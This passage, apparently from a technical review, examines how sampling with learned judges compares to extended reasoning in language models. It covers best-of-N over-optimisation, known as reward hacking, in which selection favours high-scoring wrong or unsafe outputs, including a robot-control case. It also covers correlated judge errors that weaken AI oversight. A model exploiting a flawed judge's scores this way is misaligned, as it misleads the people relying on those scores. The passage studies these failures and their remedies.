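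In the harder version, the model faces a series of junctions, each with a short route, a long route and a dead end that it can't tell apart without following them. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small models from scratch on three kinds of written reasoning: the shortest route only, a complete route that could include detours, and a whole search, including dead ends.

With the puzzle's depth set to five, the model that wrote out its search always found a valid route. The model that wrote complete routes did so 11% of the time, and the one that wrote shortest routes never did in the test. The shortest-route model behaved as if it guessed at every junction, which succeeds with probability

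1 / (3 × 4^(d−1))

at depth d. At depth five that is one in 768, so a 95% chance of at least one valid route takes about 2,300 samples. At depth ten it takes about 2.4 million. No better judge could reduce these numbers, because the check was already exact. It simply confirmed that the written route started at the right point, followed real connections and ended at one of the destinations.

Next, the researchers limited the length of the searching model's working and divided a fixed number of tokens among one or more attempts. One long attempt beat several short ones at every total budget. Three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters followed a similar pattern with majority voting, needing about a thousand tokens per attempt before extra attempts helped. Once attempts were long enough, extra attempts became the better use of further compute. The researchers caution that their results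 cover only this kind of puzzle, and that the look-up model behind the sharpest proofs approximates what language models do.

Sampling and filtering also helped the guessing models by providing training data. After four rounds of training on its own verified routes, the complete-route model improved from 21% to 92% at depth three, and its working grew longer. The filter helped the model learn to search, but it did not make searching unnecessary.

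### Why the two results differ

The two studies point in opposite directions because the chance of success falls at different rates when the model does less work. The judges don't explain the disagreement, since both studies included an exact checker, a proof checker in one and a route check in the other.

Suppose one reasoned attempt costs as much as c unreasoned ones and succeeds with probability r, while an unreasoned attempt succeeds with probability p. With an exact checker, sampling wins if

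1 − (1 − p)^c > r

If c is 4 and r is 60%, an unreasoned attempt needs to be right only about 20% of the time. Many contest problems probably meet that condition for a strong model. In the ten-step task, p is about 0.1%, so c would need to be about 940.

"Unreasoned" also means different things in the two studies. With its thinking passage removed, the DeepSeek model still wrote out a solution line by line, in a style it had learned from a reasoning model. It lost mostly exploration and reconsideration. The short chains in the puzzles, by contrast, lacked steps that the answer depended on.

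Other work supports a division by type of task. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) reports from an existing benchmark that extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, graphs, arithmetic, geometry, logic and strategic games, but that answers to simple factual questions improve little and sometimes get worse. *AdaptThink* (2025) found that thinking notably helped only on challenging problems. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) argues for using more compute on individual answers because, once parallel sampling has solved the easy problems, each further problem it solves often takes exponentially more compute.

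More reasoning isn't always better, either. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that, among several reasoned answers sampled for each mathematics question, the one with the shortest thinking was right more often than a random one, by 2.2 to 15.7 points on average. Longer thinking may not have caused the errors, because a model that is stuck tends to keep going. Even so, a crude rule based on length can help select answers without a learned judge.

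### Counting the cost of the judge

A fair comparison has to count the compute used by the judge as well as the generator, and Yang and colleagues observe that few earlier studies counted both toward the same limit. Some comparisons don't even give the generators equal token limits. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) ran the same Qwen3 models with and without thinking, but allowed 32,768 tokens in one mode and 4,096 in the other. The paper attributes its results partly to this difference.

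The judge can easily use more compute than the generator. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) estimates compute as two operations per parameter for each token. By that estimate, a 7-billion-parameter judge uses more than twice as much compute to read a solution as a 3-billion-parameter generator uses to write it, and the paper tests such a pair. With judges of only 19 million parameters, its guided method used fewer tokens and less estimated compute than the compute-heavy alternatives.

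Judges can be that small because they can reuse the generator's work. *HSRM* (2026) reads the internal states the generator has already computed instead of processing the text again. On GSM8K, it matched a 7-billion-parameter step-level judge for the larger generators tested, using about a hundred-thousandth of the compute per candidate. GSM8K is easy by current standards, so the same saving may not be possible on harder problems.

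A judge that uses little compute might also have to give up its own reasoning. *CoVerRL* (2026) trained a small Qwen3 model to verify answers with its extended reasoning turned off. Within 100 training steps, the model's responses shrank from over 500 tokens to bare verdicts, and it judged less accurately than the version that reasoned. A system that pairs unreasoned samples with a judge that reasons at length has moved the reasoning from the generator to the judge, and a fair compute budget would include it.

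With three votes per pair, the committee built on GPT-5.4 nano cost $1.10 per software issue and resolved 76.2% of the issues. Sunkaraneni and colleagues compare this with a published result for Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking, which resolved 76.4% at $1.05 per issue. So a small model with selection can perform about as well as a much larger one at a similar price. However, prices, caching and agent software all differed, and the small model's attempts were themselves long and exploratory.

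### A test that would settle it

None of these studies has all the parts of a decisive test. The junction puzzles have a known depth, but the researchers used an exact check rather than a learned judge. The contest problems have no known depth, and the selection rule was a vote or a confidence score. The beam-search experiments had learned judges but no generator that reasoned at length.

A better experiment would use tasks whose depth the researcher can set, such as the junction puzzles or long calculations. One model would attempt them with and without reasoning, under the same total budget for writing and judging. The same learned judge would choose among finished answers in both conditions. In a third condition, it would also check the unreasoned attempts step by step. An exact check, used only for scoring, would measure separately how often the pool contained a correct answer and how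 often the judge chose it.

The depth at which unreasoned sampling starts to do worse than reasoning would then show how far sampling can replace reasoning for that model. If the number of unreasoned samples needed grows exponentially with depth while the compute needed for reasoning grows in proportion to it, sampling can replace reasoning only on shallow tasks. But if checking each step keeps the compute for unreasoned attempts roughly proportional to depth too, a good enough judge of partial work can replace much of the generator's reasoning.

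## Whether more samples make the choice worse

When a system picks at random among the candidates its judge accepts, a larger pool never lowers accuracy, though the gains level off. If the system instead returns the highest-scoring candidate, accuracy can rise, peak and then fall almost to zero as the pool grows, even with a judge that is nearly always right.

### One misleading answer in a thousand

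Suppose half of a generator's candidates for a problem are correct, and one in a thousand is a wrong answer that the judge scores above everything else, perhaps because it is long and neatly laid out. The judge ranks every correct candidate above the other wrong ones.

Best-of-N succeeds if the pool contains a correct candidate and no misleading one. The chance that none of the N candidates is misleading is 0.999^N. Subtracting the chance that all N are ordinary wrong answers gives

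success = 0.999^N − 0.499^N

The table compares this with the same judge used as a filter. The filter's threshold lets through every correct candidate and every misleading one, and the system picks at random among those.

| Candidates | Highest score | Random pick among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 99% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 90% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.8% |

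Highest-score selection works best with a pool of nine candidates. Adding candidates up to that point mostly reduces the risk of having no correct one. Adding more mostly raises the chance that the pool contains the misleading answer, which is selected whenever it appears. With the filter, a misleading answer in a pool of 1,000 is only as likely to be chosen as each of about 500 correct ones.

### Precision at the top of the score range

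Iyengar gives the general formula. Sort the judge's scores into bins from lowest to highest. Let R_b be the chance that a random candidate falls in bin b or lower, and let q_b be the share of candidates in bin b that are correct. The highest score in the pool falls in bin b with probability R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N. If the system breaks ties at random,

success = Σ_b (R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × q_b

As N grows, the winner almost certainly comes from the highest bin the generator can reach, so the success rate approaches that bin's precision. How well the judge sorts candidates in lower bins stops mattering. In the worked example, the top bin contains only misleading answers, so the success rate approaches zero.

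The formula also implies that best-of-N can get worse with more candidates only if, in some range of scores, candidates with higher scores are less likely to be correct. This is because drawing more candidates never lowers the winning score.

### The slope of the ROC curve

The judge's ROC curve, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true-positive rate on the vertical axis, shows the same limit. The judge accepts nothing at the origin and everything at the top right. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up for each newly accepted correct candidate and right for each wrong one. A steep start therefore means the highest-scoring candidates are mostly correct.

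Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, study rejection sampling, in which the system keeps drawing candidates until one scores above a threshold. A stricter threshold takes more draws. If p is the chance that a candidate is correct and m is the curve's slope at the origin, accuracy tends to

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

as the threshold tightens. This is the precision ceiling for accept-or-reject selection, with m in place of the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate. If p is 0.2, a slope of 9 gives a limit of 69% and a slope of 36 gives 90%. If some correct candidates outscore every wrong one, the system can reach 100% with a finite average number of draws.

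In the worked example, the curve stays at zero until the false-positive rate reaches 0.002, then jumps to 1. Its slope at the origin is zero, and so is the limit. Yet the area under the curve, a common summary of a judge's quality, is 0.998 out of 1. This area is the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one, so rare wrong candidates with the highest scores barely lower it.

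Dorner and colleagues prove that, under weak assumptions, rejection sampling is more accurate than best-of-N for the same average compute. Both methods approach the same accuracy as compute grows without limit. Experiments with Qwen and Llama models on GSM8K and MATH-500 supported these results.

So a filter's safety depends on its threshold. The filter in the table stays at 99.8% because its threshold is fixed. If an engineer kept raising the threshold, the filter would eventually accept only misleading answers. Best-of-N in effect raises the threshold with every added candidate. Rejection sampling lets the engineer choose where to stop, though it is harder to run in parallel and controls the number of draws only indirectly.

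### Predicting large pools from small ones

Results with few samples depend mainly on the top right of the ROC curve, while results with many samples depend on the region near the origin. The curve's shape in one region is little help in predicting its shape in the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that even when rejection sampling's accuracy is known exactly at every budget up to some limit, its eventual accuracy could still be 0% or 100%. If the curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right, accuracy can't decline. But even then, accuracy that is still rising at the largest budget tested might improve no further or might reach 100%.

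They also show this on a GSM8K question, where different judges gave similar accuracy with few samples but diverged as the number of samples grew. In a simulated case, the judge whose accuracy rose faster at first soon stalled, and the slower one overtook it.

In the worked example, a test with ten candidates could easily miss the problem, because the flawed judge succeeds 98.9% of the time and a flawless one 99.9%. With 1,000 candidates, the flawed judge succeeds 37% of the time and the flawless one 100%.

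Extrapolation can still work over a modest range. On SWE-Bench Verified, Iyengar fitted a power law to the results of picking the highest-scoring of two to six attempts per issue, then used it to predict the results for up to 16 attempts, with an average error of 1.6 percentage points. But a pool of 16 is too small to reveal a mistake that occurs once in a thousand candidates.

### Early evidence of over-optimisation

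Cobbe and colleagues found in their 2021 work on GSM8K that accuracy rose as their trained verifier chose from more solutions, then fell beyond several hundred samples per problem. A fall in true quality when selection pushes a judge's score too far is usually called over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, fitted a formula to the decline. They treated one reward model as the truth and trained other judges to imitate its preferences, which let them measure "true" reward on many outputs. To measure how far selection had moved the output, they used the KL divergence. If the generator writes output y with probability π₀(y) and the selecting system returns it with probability π(y), then

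KL = Σ_y π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The KL divergence between the system's outputs and the model's original proposals is the average, over the outputs the system returns, of the logarithm of how many times likelier selection made each one. Beirami and colleagues proved that for best-of-N it is at most log N − (N−1)/N. The formula comes from u, the winner's percentile in the judge's ranking, written as a fraction. With continuous scores, u has density N × u^(N−1). The average logarithm of that density is log N + (N−1) × E[log u], and E[log u] is −1/N.

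Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the change in true reward under best-of-N roughly followed

d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the judge. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears at twice that value. By the KL formula, d is about 1.2 for ten candidates, 1.9 for 100 and 2.4 for 1,000. A judge whose gain peaks at 100 candidates would therefore keep about 92% of it at 1,000 and 74% at 10,000. This decline is much gentler than in the worked example, where every candidate at the very top of the range is wrong. Over-optimisation can evidently be anything from a slow loss to a collapse, depending on how the judge's errors are distributed among its highest scores.

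### Reward error, coverage and pool size

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove how large the loss can be in general. They measure the judge by its reward error ε², the average squared difference between its score and true quality over the generator's outputs. They measure the generator by a coverage coefficient C, which compares it with a target that does the task well. C is the target's probability of writing an output divided by the generator's, averaged over the target's outputs. A larger C means worse coverage, unlike a larger pass@N.

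If quality runs from 0 to R and N is large enough, the shortfall of best-of-N from the target is at most a constant times

R × C × log(R/ε)/N + √(N × ε²)

The first term reflects the risk that the pool lacks a good candidate, and it shrinks as N grows. The second reflects the judge's mistakes and grows with N. Selection can make an output up to N times as likely, so the judge's average squared error can be up to N times as large on returned outputs as on the generator's outputs.

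In the worked example, ε² is about 0.001 if the judge gives scores near 1 to correct and misleading answers and 0 to the rest. Ignoring constants, the second term is 10 percentage points for ten candidates and 100 for 1,000. The actual losses are 1 and 63 points, so the bound is loose in this case. But Huang and colleagues construct problems on which the loss grows in proportion to √(N × ε²), apart from logarithmic factors.

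The best choice of N balances the two terms and leaves a loss of roughly (Cε²)^(1/3). The best guarantee any method can offer is a loss of roughly √(Cε²). With C near 1 and ε² at 0.001, these are about 0.10 and 0.03. On some problems, no pool size brings best-of-N's loss down to the lower value.

Tasks with only right and wrong answers are an exception. If the generator answers correctly with probability p, the target can be its correct answers, each made 1/p times as likely. Because every correct answer needs the same boost, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the best possible guarantee. But the right N may differ from one prompt to the next, and a user may have no way to know it.

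Their corrected algorithm separates the size of the pool from the degree of trust in the judge. It works in three steps:

1. Draw N candidates and give each the weight max(0, score − t)/β, where β is a caution setting. Choose the cutoff t so that the average weight is 1.
2. Go through a batch of candidates, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first one accepted, or an extra candidate if none is.

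No output can become more than about R/β times as likely, however large the pool is. Suppose the judge in the worked example scores correct answers 0.9, misleading answers 1 and all others 0. With β at 0.1, the cutoff is about 0.70, so a correct answer has weight 2 and a misleading one has weight 3. The system returns a misleading answer about 0.3% of the time for any large pool. With β at 0.0001, the cutoff reaches 0.9 and only misleading answers have any weight.

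So the protection depends on β, and the ideal β depends on C and ε, which the user usually doesn't know. The guarantee also only sets a lower bound on accuracy, so accuracy can still fall as N grows if it starts above that bound.

The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. The table shows how much each method, with a budget of 8,192 candidates, changed Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on GSM8K relative to the generator alone.

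| Judge | Best-of-N | Corrected algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM, 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The correction mattered most with the weakest judge. With the two strongest judges, best-of-N at 8,192 candidates still did much better than a single sample, and the correction added nothing. The comparison gives the correction an advantage, because it uses the best β for each case but a fixed N for best-of-N.

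### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N uses the whole pool but doesn't always return the top candidate. It picks candidate i with probability proportional to e^(k × score_i). A sharpness k of zero gives a random choice, and a very large k gives ordinary best-of-N. In a large pool from the worked example, with the same scores as before, soft best-of-N returns the misleading answer about 0.5% of the time when k is 10 and 98% of the time when k is 100.

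Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, propose HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing k. It takes a sample of candidates that have both judge scores and true-quality labels, then finds the setting at which further sharpening stops helping. It can also tune N for ordinary best-of-N. Needing true labels is a limitation, but the calibration happens only once, and a more expensive judge can supply the labels.

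In one test, the team generated 60,000 responses to a single summarisation prompt. They made the judge agree with true quality except among its top scores, where higher scores meant lower quality. With the top 5% reversed, tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once there were about 50 or more candidates. In another test, small judges learned from the noisy preferences of a larger reward model. Tuning avoided the decline there too, but when a judge always disagreed with true quality, the best setting was k = 0, which ignores the judge.

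The paper's theorem is weaker than its claim that reward hacking is inevitable. Under the theorem, as the number of samples N grows, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction once, so steady improvement is possible.

Guaranteeing a single turning point requires an extra condition. Suppose one candidate in a million in the worked example is a correct answer that the judge scores above the misleading one. Success is then 99% with ten candidates, about 1% with 5,000 and nearly 100% with ten million, so there are two turning points. The theorem holds for best-of-N if true quality rises and then falls at most once as the judge's score increases. Without that condition, a tuning method that finds one turning point may miss the best setting.

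### Penalising unfamiliar candidates

Another remedy, which Yu, Wu and Block (2026) call caution in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lowers the scores of candidates unlike those the judge can assess reliably. They train a small network on the generator's typical responses to predict the judge's internal representation of each one. The network predicts poorly on unusual responses, so they subtract its prediction error, times a chosen weight, from the judge's score.

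In one example, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah, so the difference between Raymond and David is 100 pounds. A long, step-by-step response halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and got 50. The judge ranked it first out of 1,000 responses, but the penalty moved it down to 996th.

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the judge, with pools of up to 512 samples. The researchers trained the penalty only on GSM8K. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best pool size, then at 512 samples.

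| Selection score | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Judge with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the loss everywhere, but no method avoided it entirely. Yu and colleagues describe the combined method as improving steadily on GSM8K, but their figures show that at 512 samples it is 1.5 points below its peak.

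On MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the system did better when it ignored the judge's score. The experiment therefore shows that familiarity can be a better guide than a poor judge, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty can correct a good judge's mistakes. Part of the benefit may come from format. The long laundry answer also lacked the required format, while on another problem the penalty favoured a short, correct answer that had it.

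The penalty also works less well when the predictor is too good. Larger predictors matched the judge's representations more closely but made selection less accurate, apparently because they also predicted unusual responses well. On a hard problem, the correct solution may itself be unusual, so a strong penalty could discard the rare success that a large pool is meant to find.

### Robot actions and a flawed simulator

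The gains from softer selection were smaller in a robotics experiment. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot-control model propose up to 75 short action sequences at a time. A physics simulator judged each sequence by predicting its progress and safety violations. The researchers added errors to the simulator, either by misplacing objects in its predictions or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly. Adding errors deliberately allows a clean comparison with a perfect simulator, but a learned judge may err in different ways.

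More candidates still helped on average. Across all 60 tasks and the three kinds of error, increasing the candidates from one to 75 raised the safe completion rate from 43.8% to 47.0%, or to 49.8% with the perfect simulator. But results on some tasks got much worse. On one that involved handing over a soda, safe completion fell from 50% with five candidates to 10% with 75. The researchers picked out such cases to show the effect, and each task had only ten runs per setting.

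Another rule considered only actions the simulator predicted to be safe. On the same saved decisions, it chose an action that was actually unsafe 95 times with five candidates and 161 times with 75. A safety filter that relies on the same flawed predictions can't remove these actions.

With 75 candidates, the best soft setting changed safe completion as follows:

| Error in the simulator | Highest score | Soft selection |
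|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Objects misplaced | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each figure comes from 600 runs and has a 90% margin of about 3.4 points, so even the larger gains could partly be chance. Each row also uses the best of four sharpness settings, chosen on the same tasks, and the best setting differed between rows. Khattar and colleagues call soft selection a modest remedy, which seems right. Re-weighting safety against progress helped on one group of tasks, but across held-out tasks it had little effect on safe completion when the arm responded too strongly and reduced it when the arm responded too weakly.

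### Testing whether a remedy holds

A convincing test would tune the remedy on one set of problems with pools of about 100 candidates, then fix its settings and measure true accuracy on new problems with pools of 10,000 or more. It would compare the remedy with a fixed-threshold filter and with best-of-N at its best pool size. Without the second comparison, the remedy might look good only because ordinary best-of-N was using far too many candidates.

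The test also has to be large enough to find rare mistakes. If misleading answers appear with probability g, they lower best-of-N's success rate by at most N × g. To keep this loss below five percentage points with 1,000 candidates, g must be below 1 in 20,000. Seeing no misleading answers in 60,000 independent candidates for a problem would establish this limit on g with about 95% confidence. Researchers would need true labels only for the highest-scoring candidates, so the test is practical wherever a program can check answers.

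Researchers should then repeat the test with a stronger generator, which may make new kinds of mistakes that the judge misses. If accuracy stays level well beyond the pool sizes used for tuning, the remedy works over that range. If accuracy peaks at 5,000 candidates instead of 500, the remedy has only delayed the decline.

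## Whether judges miss the same errors as generators

A judge is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to the generator's. If a judge solves Tim's streaming problem itself and misreads "each" as the generator did, it will also get $42, so it will accept that answer and reject the correct $34. It may catch other mistakes, but most of the generator's proposals contain this one. Adding more judges won't help if they all misread the word too.

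### When more judges lower precision

Voting works well if judges err independently. Suppose each judge accepts 90% of correct candidates and 30% of wrong ones. A majority of nine independent judges would accept 99.9% of the correct candidates and only 10% of the wrong ones. But if all nine judges accept the same 30% of wrong candidates, the majority would also accept 30%, just as one judge does.

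Iyengar models this by giving each candidate a number q, the chance that a single call to a judge accepts it. With enough calls, a majority vote accepts nearly every candidate with q above one half and rejects nearly every candidate below it. Let T_k and F_k be the shares of correct and wrong candidates that a majority of k calls accepts. The precision ceiling depends on the ratio of the two, so k calls lower it exactly when

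F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1

Voting lowers precision when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong candidates have q = 0.75 and the rest have q = 0.05, so a single call accepts 47% of wrong candidates on average. Every call accepts the same 90% of correct candidates. With unlimited calls, the vote accepts 60% of wrong candidates and still accepts 90% of correct ones. If 40% of the generator's candidates are correct, voting lowers precision from 56% to 50%.

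Precision can rise even when false acceptances increase. If every correct candidate had q = 0.6, voting would raise their acceptance rate from 60% to 100%, and precision would rise from 46% to 53%.

The table compares nine judge calls with one on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Each call went to a judge chosen at random from a group of eight language models.

| Effect of nine calls instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
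|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of correct answers | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Precision ceiling on individual questions | fell on 61% | rose on 86% |
| Average precision ceiling | about 72%, unchanged | 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Success rate, by pool size | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 (N = 4), +3.3 (N = 16), +4.8 (N = 64) |

The difference comes from how the judges split on wrong answers. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a vote accepts them too. On GPQA, wrong answers were more often accepted by only a minority of judges, so the vote rejected many that a single call would have accepted. One possible reason is that a flawed derivation can look valid to any judge that doesn't redo it, while catching a mistake about graduate-level science depends more on which facts the judge has learned.

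Extra judge calls also use compute that could produce more candidates. When a judge call used as much compute as generating a candidate, always making nine calls did worse than the best allocation by 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 points on GPQA. Always making one call did worse by 0.1 points on MATH-500 and 2.6 points on GPQA.

Calling the same judge repeatedly can reduce noise in its verdicts, as Kwok and colleagues found with averaged marks, but it can't remove a mistake the judge makes every time.

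### How many judges a panel is worth

Researchers measure shared mistakes with the correlation between two judges' errors. Two judges that are each wrong on 30% of items would both be wrong on 9% of items if their errors were independent, and on about 17% if the correlation were 0.39.

For n judges with average error correlation ρ, the variance of the average vote is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n times that of a single vote. For independent judges the factor would be 1/n, so the panel is worth

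n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so a panel with a correlation of 0.36 can never be worth more than 2.8 judges. The table applies the formula to panels from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for e-commerce, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). The correlation in the last row is worked back from the panel's reported effective size.

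| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Independent judges it is worth | Limit for a larger panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

In the first panel, all nine judges were wrong together on 51 items, or 5.1%. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On about half of these items, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction", so they shared a specific bias.

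Using judges from different model families makes their errors less correlated, but not independent. In *SynthAVE*, the error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Even at the lower correlation, a panel is equivalent to at most about three independent judges. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

These correlations combine two kinds of error, accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones, so they aren't enough to determine whether a vote will raise or lower precision.

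### The same model, the same family and other families

The judge and the generator are most closely related when one model does both jobs. *Beyond Solving* (Lu et al., ICLR 2026) compared this arrangement with judges from the same family as the generator and from other families. The study tested 37 models on nine benchmarks, ranging from Sudoku and arithmetic to graduate-level science.

The verifier gain (precision minus the generator's accuracy) was smallest when a model judged its own answers, somewhat larger when it judged those of other models in its family, and largest when it judged those of other families. Stronger judges were lenient towards wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but they accepted wrong answers from other families slightly less often than weaker judges did.

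Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, the strongest families tested, gained almost nothing from judging themselves, probably because they had already checked their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek-R1's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognise, most of the errors left in its final answer are ones it would also miss as a judge.

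Post-training for reasoning strengthened this pattern. It raised Qwen3's accuracy by 35.4% on average, lowered the gain from self-judging and raised the gain from judging other model families. The gain from self-judging fell partly because a more accurate generator leaves less room for improvement. But the models also accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers after the training. The training may have reinforced their blind spots, or their remaining errors may have been subtler.

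Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were in wording and content. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. This is consistent with shared errors, but generator strength could also explain it. Two strong models often write similar solutions because both are right, and a strong model's few errors are harder for any judge to catch.

Gains were larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on tests of knowledge, where a model that lacks a fact when answering also lacks it when checking the answer.

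Choosing a judge from another family may become less useful over time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that language-model judges favour models similar to themselves.

### Which errors a stronger judge catches

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The researchers defined a question's difficulty by how often the models answered it correctly.

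Judges accepted fewer correct answers on harder problems, but their ability to reject wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, and that answer was more likely to be wrong on a harder problem. A judge could then reject a correct solution because it differed from the judge's own.

The generator's strength mainly affected how often judges caught wrong answers. As a judge, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution, its approval would multiply the odds of correctness by 3.1 for the weaker generator and by only 1.2 for the stronger one. The judge and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, but nearly all the judges showed a similar decline. Wrong solutions from weak generators tended to contradict themselves,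 while those from strong generators tended to carry an early mistake, such as a missed case, consistently through to the end.

A stronger judge helped most on problems of medium difficulty with weak or medium generators. On hard mathematics problems, the average of the judges' rates of accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones levelled off at about 65%. GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on very easy problems, very hard problems, or answers from strong generators, and neither judge helped much in those cases.

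Zhou and colleagues conclude that larger judges alone won't overcome these limits. Their results support this for the models they tested, but a problem counted as "hard" if it was hard for those same models. A newer judge that solves such problems easily might not level off at the same point.

A judge can also make up for a weaker generator. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B shrank from 10.3 points to 2.5 when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

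### Training a model to check its own work

A model may miss its own errors because it lacks the knowledge to recognise them or because it has had little practice at checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of practice. They trained one copy of each of three small Qwen2.5 models to answer mathematics problems and another copy only to judge its own answers. The second copy was rewarded only for correct verdicts, and it trained on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers.

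The table shows how well the models then judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and how accurately they solved problems themselves, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Model | Judging, before training | Judging, trained to answer | Judging, trained to judge | Answering, trained to answer | Answering, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
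| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

For the two smaller models, training to answer had little effect on judging or made it worse, while training to judge improved judging and produced answers about as good as those from training to answer. The largest model tested, with 7 billion parameters, used about a quarter as many tokens per answer when trained to judge as when trained to answer. At this size, however, training to answer improved judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training to judge. This result gives little support to the claim that better generation doesn't bring better verification, and results from larger models might give even less.

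Practice evidently helps a model recognise some mistakes it would otherwise miss. But Chen and colleagues discarded problems on which every sampled answer was wrong, because these offered little useful training signal. A blind spot would be most complete on those problems, so the experiment doesn't show that training can remove one. It also covered only mathematics.

*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that language models are often less accurate at checking answers than at solving the same tasks. Such a judge can still help if it is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one.

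### Judges that age

A judge trained on one generation of models may be less reliable on the next. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models as judges, each with three training methods. The judges learned to pick the correct answer from pairs containing one right and one wrong answer by the same generator. One set of answers came from older models that solved 17–26% of a set of Olympiad-style problems, and the other came from mostly newer models that solved 42–50%.

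All nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Training on the stronger models' answers instead improved accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points. Continuing to train a judge from the first group on the stronger models' answers recovered much of the loss; for one judge, the drop shrank from 5.5 points to 2.9.

Unfamiliarity probably explains at least part of the drop, even if stronger answers are also harder to judge. Eight of the nine judges trained on strong answers did better on them than on weak ones. Retraining can fix unfamiliarity, and the retrained judges remained usable on the older models' answers, where their accuracy was between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than that of judges trained on those answers.

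Judges' performance often dropped more on new questions than on answers from new generators. Judges did up to 10.2 points worse on questions absent from their training than on new answers to familiar questions. A team that retrains its judge for every new generator could therefore still overestimate the judge by testing it on old questions.

### Evidence from outside the models

A judge can avoid some shared mistakes by using evidence that doesn't come from a language model's reading of the task, most clearly by running a program. When Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on the CodeContests example tests, the tests for most problems rejected every wrong program. A typical call to a language-model judge, by contrast, accepted half of the wrong answers on MATH-500. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but the tests' errors clearly overlapped much less with the generator's.

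With these tests as the judge, success rose from 2.9% to 15.3% as the compute budget per problem grew 64-fold. The generators were the main remaining limit because they never solved most of the problems.

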